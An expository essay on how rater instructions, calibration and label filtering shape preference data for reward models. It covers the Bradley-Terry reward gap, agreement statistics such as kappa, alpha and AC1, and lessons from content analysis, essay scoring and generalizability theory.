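# Rater instructions, calibration and agreement in the preference data behind reward models

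## From a rater's choice to a reward model

A reward model is a language model that gives each response a score, higher for responses people would prefer. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which one a rater preferred. The rater may be a person or another language model. Developers then train a second model, the one users talk to, to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is a standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

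Raters disagree a lot, so developers write instructions, run practice rounds, turn away weak raters and throw out doubtful labels. They then report how often the remaining raters agree, usually as a sign of quality. But agreement can rise because raters got better at noticing which response is preferable, or because they learned to apply somebody else's rule. Sometimes that rule is exactly what the developer wants. Following one pair of responses from the rater's choice to the reward model shows why the difference matters.

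### One pair on the rater's screen

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs with four raters each. The prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words on factors to consider, while the other is 53 words and mostly answers that it depends on the person. Nothing in the prompt settles which response is better, so the label depends heavily on who the rater is and what the developer has told them.

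The choice of raters can affect which responses are preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test that covered, among other things, spotting potentially harmful text. That skill probably makes no difference to ratings of the necklace pair, but it could easily affect ratings for another MultiPref prompt, which asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

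Rater instructions can be descriptive, where raters give their own judgment, or prescriptive, where they apply a standard that someone else wrote. The instructions for the dataset in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns assistants that remember facts about their users, were largely descriptive. Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions did not present more personalization as better. If they had included the prescriptive line "if both responses are correct, prefer the shorter", nearly every rater would have chosen the 53-word response in the necklace pair, including those who liked the long one.

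Calibration, which uses practice items, feedback and discussion to train raters to judge alike, can have the same effect without changing the written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained their raters at the start and answered questions in a shared chat room. If a rater asked there about long lists and a researcher replied that they were padding, the reply would act as a new rule for the project. Worked examples also add rules. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave raters about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled, and acknowledged that the written instructions therefore did not fully define the task.

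The answer options also matter. If raters can only choose A or B, those with no preference still have to pick one, and the data doesn't distinguish their choices from real preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

Finally, somebody decides which labels to keep. Researchers on the same project dropped 151 of their 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, leaving 821 from 87 participants. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again. Their "slightly better" choices were not very consistent between sessions, so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. That is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it tends to exclude close calls like the necklace pair from the test. Removing whole raters can also change results.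 In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out the least consistent raters in one harm-rating dataset flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### From the label to the reward

Suppose the label has survived all this and the long response won. Call the reward model's score for the winner $r_w$ and its score for the loser $r_l$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring the winner depends only on the difference between the scores:

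$$P(w \text{ beats } l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Economists have long used the same formula under the name of binary logit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing, over all pairs, the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

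If the two scores are equal, the loss on a label is 0.69 whichever way the label goes. Say the long necklace response is already ahead by 1.63. Another label in its favour then costs only 0.18, while a label for the short response costs 1.81. Every label for the long response pushes the gap up a little, by an amount proportional to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, and every label for the short one pushes it down in proportion to $\sigma(\text{gap})$. These pushes balance when $\sigma(\text{gap})$ equals the share of labels that the long response wins. If that share is $p$, the gap settles at

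$$r_w - r_l = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reward gap between two responses is therefore the log odds of the winning share. It does not separately record how much raters cared or why they chose one response over the other.

Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and averaged the loss over those pairs. In practice, most pairs in most datasets get only a few labels, so a reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs, and $p$ is then roughly the share of wins among them.

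The next step turns scores into behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues trained their language model to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Under that arrangement the best possible policy (the policy is the model's probability of giving each response $y$ to a prompt $x$) has a simple form:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model was equally likely to write either necklace response, a reward gap of 1.63 with $\beta = 1$ makes the long one about five times as likely as the short one, which matches the raters' split. With $\beta = 0.5$ it becomes 26 times as likely, so a weak penalty can make the assistant nearly always give the response that a solid majority of raters preferred.

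Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the policy equation to express the reward in terms of the ratio between the new policy and the original one, then trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy still learns from the raters' labels, so it can learn any rule behind them as easily as a reward model can.

### Measuring agreement

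The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) object in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that it has no meaningful zero. Two raters who flip coins to choose between two options agree half the time on average, so 60% agreement is only 10 percentage points above chance.

Chance-corrected agreement tries to fix this. If $A$ is the observed agreement and $E$ the agreement that chance alone would produce, most coefficients have the form

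$$\frac{A-E}{1-E}$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They differ mainly in how they estimate $E$.

Cohen's kappa computes $E$, the agreement expected by chance, from each rater's own label frequencies. If two raters each accept 90% of items, they will both accept 81% and both reject 1% by chance, so $E$ is 82%.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha pools the labels of all raters, so it can handle any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales.

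Gwet's AC1 defines chance agreement differently. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argues that raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that very lopsided labels are a sign of little guessing. For two categories, this gives a chance agreement of $E = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of items that raters put in one category.

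These choices make little difference when labels are balanced and a huge difference when they are not. Suppose two raters each accept or reject 100 responses, and each accepts half:

| Balanced labels | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 40 | 10 |
| A rejects | 10 | 40 |

Now suppose each accepts 90:

| Skewed labels | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 10 |
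| A rejects | 10 | 0 |

Percent agreement is the same in both, and the rest is not:

| | Balanced | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Gwet regards the low kappa as a defect, and gives an example in which raters agree on 94.4% of cases while Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly negative. Two careful raters can indeed get a very low kappa merely because bad responses are rare. But in the skewed table, each rater rejected ten responses, and they had none in common. If the labels are meant to teach a reward model what an unacceptable response looks like, the kappa of −0.11 is the more useful number.

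Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa because it can rise when one rater becomes more lenient than the other. If all 20 disagreements in the balanced table were responses that A accepted and B rejected, A would accept 60 responses and B only 40. Kappa would rise from 0.60 to 0.62, while alpha would stay the same.

Labels in real reward-model data can be skewed. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models labelled the same responses. They agreed on faithfulness 84.3% of the time, but expected chance agreement was 74.7%, so Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.379. On a more evenly split question about the type of answer, they agreed 99.9% of the time and kappa was 0.998. Despite the low kappa for faithfulness, 91.7% of preference pairs kept their direction and 1.2% reversed when the researchers rebuilt them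 from the other raters' labels.

Preference pairs mostly avoid the problem. If software randomly decides which response appears on the left, each rater will pick the left one about half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50%, and kappa is roughly twice the proportion of agreement, minus one (leaving ties aside). The same arithmetic holds for any evenly split yes-or-no judgment. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), two raters judged whether a remembered preference should apply in a given situation. They agreed 99.25% of the time, with a kappa of 0.985.

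All of these coefficients measure reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. They don't measure validity, the degree to which it captures what it is meant to capture. Raters told to choose whichever response has more words will agree almost perfectly, but their labels are valid only if they are supposed to represent word count. Ghafouri and colleagues give a subtler example of a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else. That rater could be perfectly consistent and still be measuring the wrong thing.

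### Error and taste

Ouyang and colleagues report that their training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which for preference pairs is a kappa of about 0.45. What would have to be true of the raters for them to agree at this rate?

To keep things simple, suppose that on every pair one response wins 83.6% of judgments. Two raters then both choose it with probability 0.836², or 69.9%, and both choose the other with probability 0.164², or 2.7%, which adds up to 72.6%. (Real datasets mix easy pairs with toss-ups, so the uniform 83.6% is only a stand-in.)

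In a hypothetical "error world", all raters share the same preference, but each chooses the wrong response 16.4% of the time through haste or misreading. In a "taste world", raters make no mistakes, but on each pair 83.6% of people firmly prefer one response and 16.4% firmly prefer the other.

If each rater sees each pair once, the winning share, percent agreement, kappa and the reward gap of 1.63 are the same in both worlds. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for variation that obscures a true label and "signal" for disagreement that comes from raters' own beliefs and experiences. By these definitions, the 16.4% is all noise in the error world and all signal in the taste world, but the Bradley-Terry loss treats it the same way in both.

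*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) treats a more general version of the problem, in which the amount of noise varies between prompts, and shows that pairwise choices reveal only the reward gap divided by the noise. Doubling the reward gap therefore has the same effect on choice probabilities as halving the noise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone also cannot recover the mix of preferences in a varied group of raters, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. InstructGPT's raters produced such rankings, but the loss split them into pairs.

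Asking the same rater again is a fairly cheap way to tell the two worlds apart. In the error world, a rater's second answer is independent of the first and has the same chance of error, so test-retest agreement is 72.6%, the same as agreement between different raters. In the taste world it is 100%. In general, test-retest agreement exceeds agreement between raters by twice the variance, across raters, in the probability of choosing a given response. That variance is zero in the error world and 0.137 in the taste world, where doubling it gives the 27.4-point difference between 72.6% and 100%.

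Using retest agreement to measure random error assumes that the rater has forgotten the first answer and that slips are independent. A rater who misreads the instructions the same way every time will also score 100%, so a high retest figure rules out random error but not consistent misunderstanding.

Zhang and colleagues found that raters substantively disagreed on about 39% of MultiPref pairs. When they reviewed samples of disagreements from two datasets by hand, over 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. These factors suggest differences in taste, but a reader can nearly always find a difference in style between two responses, and finding one does not show that the rater would make the same choice next week. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) retested raters after two weeks on four language-labelling tasks. On offensive-language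 items, raters disagreed with one another 31.7% of the time and with their own earlier labels 25.6% of the time, so most of the disagreement showed up within individuals. The study had only 16 participants and used items that earlier raters had split on, and its attempt to use the two agreement figures to sort items into "subjective" and "ambiguous" failed. Still, its results make it hard to assume that disagreement is mostly firm taste. Later sections cover retest results for preferences over AI responses.

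The developer should want minority labels removed if they are errors. But if they reflect what those raters actually prefer, a single score per response has to trade their preferences off against everyone else's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares this to a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's interests against each other that nobody openly chose.

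### What higher agreement does to the reward

Suppose the developer improves the process and agreement rises from 72.6% to 95%. The winning share $p$ must then satisfy $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.95$, which gives 97.4%. The learned reward gap grows from about 1.63 to 3.64. With $\beta = 1$ and two responses that started out equally likely, the assistant now favours the winner by 38 to 1, up from 5 to 1.

The developer might have achieved this by paying raters better and giving them more time, so that slips fell from 16.4% to 2.6%, or by adding the line about preferring shorter responses, which 97.4% of judgments now follow. The loss is the same either way. The rule might even favour the response that most raters used to reject, in which case the gap goes from 1.63 in one direction to 3.64 in the other, and measured agreement is just as high.

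Filtering enlarges the gap even though the raters' preferences stay the same. If each pair goes to two raters and is kept only when they agree, the favoured response wins 96.3% of the remaining pairs and the gap exactly doubles, to 3.26. Taking the majority vote of three raters raises it less, to 2.56. In both cases, two new raters shown the original pairs would still agree 72.6% of the time.

Rescaling rewards cancels a change in the gaps only if the change affects all of them equally. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their rewards to a fixed variance, and in some experiments adjusted $\beta$ to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the original model. Steps like these would cancel a doubling of every gap in the data. But a rule about length raises agreement on pairs that differ in length and leaves the others roughly alone, so the gap on length pairs becomes about 2.2 times as large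 relative to everything else. Rescaling can't undo that, so the reward gives more weight to whatever the instructions cover.

Trained reward models also deviate from the log-odds formula. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models gave similar reward gaps to pairs on which raters were split and pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. A reward model may therefore produce a large reward gap in the necklace example whether or not the raters agreed.

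The same ambiguity turns up outside preference data. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling events in video, says that higher agreement may reflect a welcome loss of arbitrary jitter or an unwelcome loss of real differences between raters. High agreement in the cases that follow could likewise mean that raters came to see the intended target more clearly or that they came to share a rule, which may or may not be what the labels were supposed to represent.

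## How content analysts train coders and test their agreement

Social scientists were training people to judge texts in the same way decades before anyone built a reward model. In their method, content analysis, coders read newspaper articles, advertisements or speeches and assign each one to categories that a researcher has defined in a codebook. The researcher then counts how often each category was used. The codebook plays the same role as rater instructions.

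Hayes and Krippendorff give an example where five coders judged 40 newspaper articles about an election race. The coders scored how strong each article made the challenger look, on a scale of 0 ("sure loser"), 1 ("somewhat competitive"), 2 ("competitive") and 3 ("likely winner"). Most articles went to four of the five coders. The coders gave identical scores on 15 articles and were at most one point apart on another 22. On one article, however, one coder rated the challenger "somewhat competitive" while two others chose "likely winner".

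### From first draft to final test

Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, describe how to get coders to agree, and followed most of this advice in their own analysis of 200 published content analyses. They drafted a coding form, tried it separately on six articles, discussed their disagreements and revised the form. They repeated this several times, until they believed that any competent, trained coder could use the form, and then ran a formal pilot test.

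For the pilot they recommend a representative sample of about 30 items, which coders judge independently and without guidance. If agreement is too low, the researcher goes back to training and revising, and replaces a coder only in extreme cases. Once the pilot succeeds, coders start on the real material, and the researcher tests agreement again on a representative sample of at least 50 items or 10% of the total. The researcher then publishes the agreement measured on this sample.

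Coders can discuss articles freely while the codebook is still a draft, since their disagreements show where it is vague. But if researchers revise a codebook to fit six articles, it may only work for those six, and coders who have argued about an article will remember how the argument ended. Having coders judge new articles separately is a much better test of the written rules.

Many researchers skip these steps or don't report them. Only 69% of the 200 articles reported any reliability result. Of those, 86% didn't say how much training the coders received. Fifteen reported that coders discussed particular items while coding the test sample, which defeats the purpose of the test. Lombard and colleagues advise researchers not to act as coders, because readers will then doubt that outsiders could apply the scheme. Two of these three researchers nevertheless coded all 200 articles between them.

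### The case for reproducible labels

Analysts train coders and test their agreement so that other people can interpret the labels. Suppose a researcher reports that local newspapers treat challengers as losers. A doubtful reader is not going to read every article, so the finding depends on what a "0" in the data means. If strangers using the same codebook would also have given those articles a 0, the reader can work back from the label to the kind of article behind it. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, calls this using the instructions in reverse. If the labels depend on an understanding that only the original coders share, nobody else knows what a 0 means, and the data support no conclusion about newspapers, however many articles the coders read.

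Krippendorff separates reliability into stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Stability, which test-retest agreement measures, means that the same coder gives the same label later. Reproducibility means that different coders, working separately from the same instructions, give the same label. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard. In practice, analysts rely on reproducibility. Accuracy would be the best evidence, but trusted standards are rare, and a researcher who already had the right label for every text wouldn't need coders. Stability is weaker evidence because a coder can keep repeating the same odd reading.

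Agreement is evidence of reproducibility only under certain conditions. Krippendorff requires that:

- coders work separately and don't communicate about the task;
- they all receive identical written instructions, and nothing else;
- other people with similar qualifications could replace them;
- there are enough of them to reflect the variety of people who will rely on the data (two may be too few);
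- the researcher can describe their selection and training well enough for someone else to repeat both;
- the sample of texts is large enough to cover the diversity of the material.

OpenAI answered InstructGPT raters' questions in a chat room, which would break the rule about written instructions unless the researchers copied every answer into the instructions. Krippendorff warns that undocumented training, discussion and consensus all produce "deceptively higher" agreement.

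Suppose two coders label 100 responses separately and agree on 80. They then discuss the other 20 until they settle every one, which raises agreement to 100%. A new pair of coders with the same codebook would presumably still agree on about 80. (OpenAI researchers comparing summaries reached about 95% agreement after discussion, a case covered later.) The 20 new labels may well be better, because discussion catches slips, but one coder may also have given way to a senior or stubborn colleague, and agreement would be 100% in either case.

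Researchers can still use labels settled by discussion. Lombard and colleagues accept discussion as one way to resolve leftover disagreements in the final dataset, alongside majority votes, an expert tie-breaker and picking one coder's answer at random. But researchers should calculate the agreement figure from the labels coders gave before the discussion. Alternatively, they can add the coders' decisions to the codebook, give it to people who missed the discussion, and test agreement again. If the new coders agree, the decisions have become part of the instructions.

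### How much agreement is enough

Krippendorff's usual advice, according to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, is to reject data with an alpha below 0.667 and, in most cases, to treat data with an alpha of 0.800 or higher as reliable. Researchers should be stricter if a mistake could endanger someone's life. The newspaper example has an alpha of 0.76, which is between the two thresholds. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate a 95% chance that alpha for the full set of articles would be below 0.800, but only about a 1% chance that it would be below 0.700.

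Few preference datasets would meet content analysts' thresholds for alpha. When raters choose between two responses in random order, an alpha of 0.800 requires about 90% agreement and 0.667 requires about 83%. The InstructGPT raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.45, so a content analyst who applied these thresholds would discard their labels.

That verdict is probably too harsh, since a reward model pools labels from many similar pairs, and random errors partly cancel out. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* distinguishes external reliability, where coders who had no part in writing the codebook can replicate the labels, from internal reliability, where only the team that wrote it can. A small team that labels everything itself may need only internal reliability. Developers have more reason to want external reliability, because they hire new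 raters and often describe the result as a model of human preferences, which is a claim about people outside the team.

There is a deeper problem with borrowing the thresholds, which is that they make most sense if each text has one right label.

### Where the right answer comes from

Content analysts call content manifest when it is on the surface of a text, such as whether an article names the challenger, and latent when it takes interpretation. Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023), in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, summarize a further distinction from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999) between pattern content, which is objectively there and can be uncovered from cues in the text, and projective content, which depends on the coder's own interpretation. Incivility is an example of projective content, since one coder may find a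 comment uncivil and another merely impolite.

The distinction affects who could tell a coder that a label is wrong. Almost anyone could spot a wrong name or word count, but it might take an expert to spot a wrong label for pattern content. When coders have to rely on their own understanding, it is hard to say what makes a label correct. In a passage that Lombard and colleagues quote, Potter and Levine-Donnerstein argue that researchers then need to show that coders' judgments are "intersubjective", meaning that different coders share them, and that readers will probably share them too.

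That answer is reasonable, but it makes agreement both the measure of reliability and most of the evidence for validity. If the coders all share a misunderstanding, or all went to the same university, there may be nothing else in the data to show it.

"The more helpful response" can be a different kind of content in different pairs. If one response converts miles to kilometres wrongly, a rater can check the conversion, so the error is pattern content at most. The gold-or-silver necklace question is mostly projective, because the raters' choices depend on what they think a good answer looks like.

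"Helpful" is also more complicated than the newspaper example because a response is helpful to a particular person, usually the user. The person asking about necklaces might be buying for a sister who never wears gold and need a two-line answer before the shop closes. Raters who unanimously prefer the 356-word response could all be wrong about what would help that user. Their agreement is useful evidence only to the extent that they resemble or understand users, so Krippendorff's demand that coders reflect the people who rely on the data matters a great deal here.

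A prescriptive rule, such as preferring the shorter of two correct responses, avoids the difficulty because the last step is then a word count, which is manifest content that anyone can check.

### Errors that coders share

Neuendorf, in *Reliability and Validity*, treats random error as a threat to reliability and nonrandom error, or bias, as a threat to validity. A small calculation shows how well bias can hide. Suppose that all raters apply the same rule to preference pairs, and that each of them slips independently on 5% of pairs. Two raters agree if both follow the rule or both slip, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Alpha is then about 0.81. Now suppose that the rule itself picks the wrong response on some of the pairs:

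| Pairs on which the shared rule is wrong | Agreement | Alpha | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 20% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 77% |
| 40% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 59% |

Alpha passes the 0.800 threshold in every row because agreement depends on how often raters misapply the rule, not on whether the rule is right. Adding raters barely improves accuracy. In the 20% row, a majority vote of three raters increases the share of correct labels from 77% to 79.6%, and no number of raters would raise it above 80%.

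Oschatz and colleagues studied a richer version of this problem with a Monte Carlo simulation, which means that they generated artificial data many times over with known errors built in. Each run had 1,000 documents, with a fifth of them truly belonging to the category of interest, and three features of a document influenced its true label. Five simulated coders then labelled the documents, making one of three types of error:

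- Random errors, like those of a tired coder who understands the codebook.
- Individual systematic errors, where each coder gives some feature too much or too little weight, but the coders' biases tend to cancel.
- Joint systematic errors, where the coders share the same distorted weights.

The researchers ran the simulation 63,000 times, with 1,000 repetitions for each combination of 21 error levels and three error types. They compared alpha with the F1 score measured against the simulated truth. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of documents put in the category that belong there) and recall (the share of documents belonging in the category that were put there).

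Joint errors lowered F1 at every level of alpha, even when alpha was high. Individual biases that cancelled out did less damage than random errors at every level of alpha, which the researchers found counterintuitive. They recommend an alpha of at least 0.8 before training a classifier on the labels, and say that researchers must avoid systematic errors of both kinds "at all costs". That last advice is hard to reconcile with the result for cancelling biases, or with their suggestion that, if coders seem to share political leanings, researchers should look for other coders whose leanings cancel them out.

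They also trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the labels to compare ways of choosing which ones to keep. Keeping only documents on which all coders agreed was the worst option. When alpha was 0.4 and coders shared their errors, the classifier's measured F1 was on average 0.15 to 0.2 higher than its true F1, and up to 0.5 higher in some runs. This is probably because the filter removes hard documents from the test data as well as the training data. Using one coder per document, or a majority vote, led to slight underestimates. A developer who keeps only unanimous preference pairs and tests the reward model on pairs filtered the same way also risks overestimating its performance.

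The simulation has a true label for every document, and anything that pulls a coder away from it counts as error. With preferences, people often dispute what counts as error. A coder who gives one feature "too much" weight resembles a rater who likes long answers. Suppose five raters' liking for length, on some scale, is +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. They disagree widely, but their average is 0. A trainer whose own liking is +1 then calibrates them until all five judge as the trainer does. Agreement rises sharply, but the average is now +1, because calibration has replaced individual leanings that cancelled out with one that all five raters share.

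Whether that is a mistake depends on what the labels are supposed to represent. If they are supposed to represent these five people, the calibrated data is biased toward long answers. If the developer has a written policy that favours thorough answers, and the policy requires +1, calibration has corrected four of the five raters. The agreement figure is the same in both cases, so somebody has to compare the labels with the target, by asking users or by checking a sample against the policy.

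### What raises agreement

Agreement is a poor guide to errors that coders share, so it helps to know what raises it. Bayerl and Paul, in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (2011), combined 346 percent-agreement figures from 96 studies in which people labelled word senses, speech sounds or features of speech such as intonation. Agreement averaged 81% and ranged from 13% to 100%.

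Raters agreed 86% of the time after intensive training (usually two days or more), 75% after light training and 70% after none. Only five studies used intensive training, and the comparison is across projects with different tasks, so some of the 16-point gap between intensive training and none may have other causes.

Training almost certainly improves validity as well as agreement in phonetic transcription, where untrained raters agreed 26% of the time (based on only three figures) and intensively trained raters 78%. People who don't know phonetic symbols can't transcribe a sound correctly, and training gives them that skill. It is less obvious what skill a rater would need to prefer one necklace answer to another. If training raised agreement on those answers by 50 points, the most likely explanation would be that raters had learned what the trainer prefers.

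Agreement was also higher in studies with fewer categories, partly because, as Bayerl and Paul acknowledge, fewer options mean more matches by chance. If a researcher merged "sure loser" with "somewhat competitive" in the newspaper data, and "competitive" with "likely winner", the coders would be unanimous on 27 of the 40 articles instead of 15. Percent agreement would rise from about 63% to 82% without any change in the coders' judgments. Alpha, however, would fall from 0.76 to 0.63. The original alpha treated one-step differences as minor, and many of those differences were between "somewhat competitive" and "competitive", which would still be in separate categories after the merge. Merging categories can be sensible if coders can't tell them apart, but here it would discard information while making percent agreement look better.

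Larger groups of raters agreed less, even though average agreement between pairs has no reason to fall when a researcher adds more people of the same kind. Bayerl and Paul suggest that a small group may not represent the full range of possible disagreements, and they recommend five or more raters for critical tasks. They suggest using few categories, intensive training and raters with similar expertise to raise agreement, and using larger groups and a stricter definition of agreement to make the labels more trustworthy.

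The results for expertise give the most reason to doubt that agreement is a sign of correctness. Experts and novices both averaged 81% agreement. In the studies of intonation and similar features, experts agreed with one another 87% of the time, as did novices, but mixed groups agreed only 78% of the time. Bayerl and Paul conclude that experts and novices were equally reliable "yet did not agree with each other". Each group apparently applied its own standard consistently. Bayerl and Paul advise choosing raters according to whose interpretation the project needs, with novices for how ordinary speakers hear a sentence and experts for technically difficult labels. The same advice applies to preference pairs, where doctors may be the right people to judge whether a medical answer is accurate, but patients are better placed to say whether they understood it.

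Agreement even varied with the reason for measuring it. It averaged 86% when researchers wanted labels for automatic systems, for instance as training data, and 74% when they were studying reliability itself. Bayerl and Paul note that researchers generally consider anything below 80% too low for training data and so don't report it. They also suspect that some teams stop working on agreement once it reaches the level their field expects. Published agreement for training data may therefore partly reflect when teams decided to stop training their raters.

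## Essay scoring and generalizability theory

Examiners who mark essays face much the same problem as content analysts, but a student's place at college may depend on their marks. Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, studied how far educated people disagree about student writing when nobody gives them a common standard. For this study, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 raters grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The raters were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives.

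Every essay received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, since with 53 raters, a single rater can add a grade that no one else gave. But the median correlation between two raters' grades was only 0.31, where 1 means the grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

More than half of the variation in grades was either random or due to the quirks of individual raters. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found substantial agreement about which papers were good, plus five "schools of thought", groups of raters with similar standards. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. The schools didn't simply match the raters' professions, since raters in each field agreed slightly more with the English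 teachers than with one another. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had found a similar pattern among 20 raters of 38 essays, with one large general factor and three weak groupings that may have been due to chance. The evidence for a common core of agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact number of schools.

An examiner can get dependable grades out of such raters by using more of them. If two raters' grades typically correlate at $c$, the average of $n$ raters has a reliability of

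$$\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}$$

With a typical correlation of 0.31 between raters, averaging nine raters' scores per paper is enough for a reliability of 0.80, and averaging all 53 would give 0.96. That average would still reflect the views of both raters who care about ideas and raters who care about spelling.

Few examination boards can pay nine people to read every essay, so examiners calibrate a smaller number of raters instead. They write a scoring guide, choose sample essays to illustrate each score, and have raters practise on the samples until they score alike. If this raises the correlation between raters to 0.67, two calibrated raters together are as reliable as nine uncalibrated ones. The two methods can still produce different grades, because the scores of nine uncalibrated raters reflect a compromise among their own standards, while calibrated raters apply the compromise chosen by whoever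 wrote the scoring guide.

Diederich later wrote a guide of this kind himself, with eight criteria that raters scored from 1 to 5, weighted and added up. Critics have blamed it, and the 1961 study behind it, for reducing writing to a formula. Haswell, once one of those critics, now thinks this is unfair because Diederich meant the scale as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences. That may well have been his intention, but once examiners add up weighted scores, the weights settle any dispute between the schools of thought. If ideas count double and wording counts once, wording contributes half as much as ideas to the total, even when the rater thinks wording matters most.

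*The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments* (Gardiner, 2004) reports a different complaint about quick overall scoring, known as holistic scoring. Critics say that holistic raters read hastily and settle on a score from their first impression. If so, raters might agree partly because they react to the same superficial features. This would be another case of the shared error that content analysts can't detect from their agreement figures.

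### The parts of a score

An examiner can't tell from a single agreement figure whether a grade depends on the rater, the essay topic or the day. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to separate these influences, and set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard textbook on it.

The researcher first chooses an object of measurement, the things the scores should tell apart. In an examination these are usually students, and in preference data they can be preference pairs. The researcher then identifies the facets, which are the conditions of measurement that could have been different, such as the rater, the occasion or the version of the instructions. The researcher must also specify the conditions over which the result should hold, called the universe of generalization. A pair's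 universe score is the average score it would get across all of these conditions. A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand in for a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones that matter.

In the simplest design, every rater judges every pair once, say by marking how strongly they prefer one response to the other. The score that rater $r$ gives to pair $p$ then breaks down into

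$$X_{pr} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_r + \nu_{pr,e}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu_p$ is how far this pair differs from the average pair, $\nu_r$ is the rater's general tendency to give high or low scores, and $\nu_{pr,e}$ is everything left over. Each of the last three terms has a variance, which researchers call a variance component. A G-study estimates these components from data. With $n_p$ pairs and $n_r$ raters, the researcher computes the mean squares ($MS$) from a standard analysis of variance and solves

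$$\sigma^2_{pr,e} = MS_{pr}, \qquad \sigma^2_p = \frac{MS_p - MS_{pr}}{n_r}, \qquad \sigma^2_r = \frac{MS_r - MS_{pr}}{n_p}$$

A D-study then uses the components to plan a measurement, by calculating how dependable the average of some other number of raters, $n'_r$, would be. There are two coefficients for this:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pr,e}/n'_r}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + (\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{pr,e})/n'_r}$$

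The relative, or generalizability, coefficient is for ranking. A strict rater who takes a point off every essay doesn't change the order of the students, so $\sigma^2_r$ doesn't count as error. The absolute, or dependability, coefficient is for decisions that depend on the level of a score, such as who passes. Here $\sigma^2_r$ does count as error, because a strict rater can fail students near the pass mark who would otherwise have passed.

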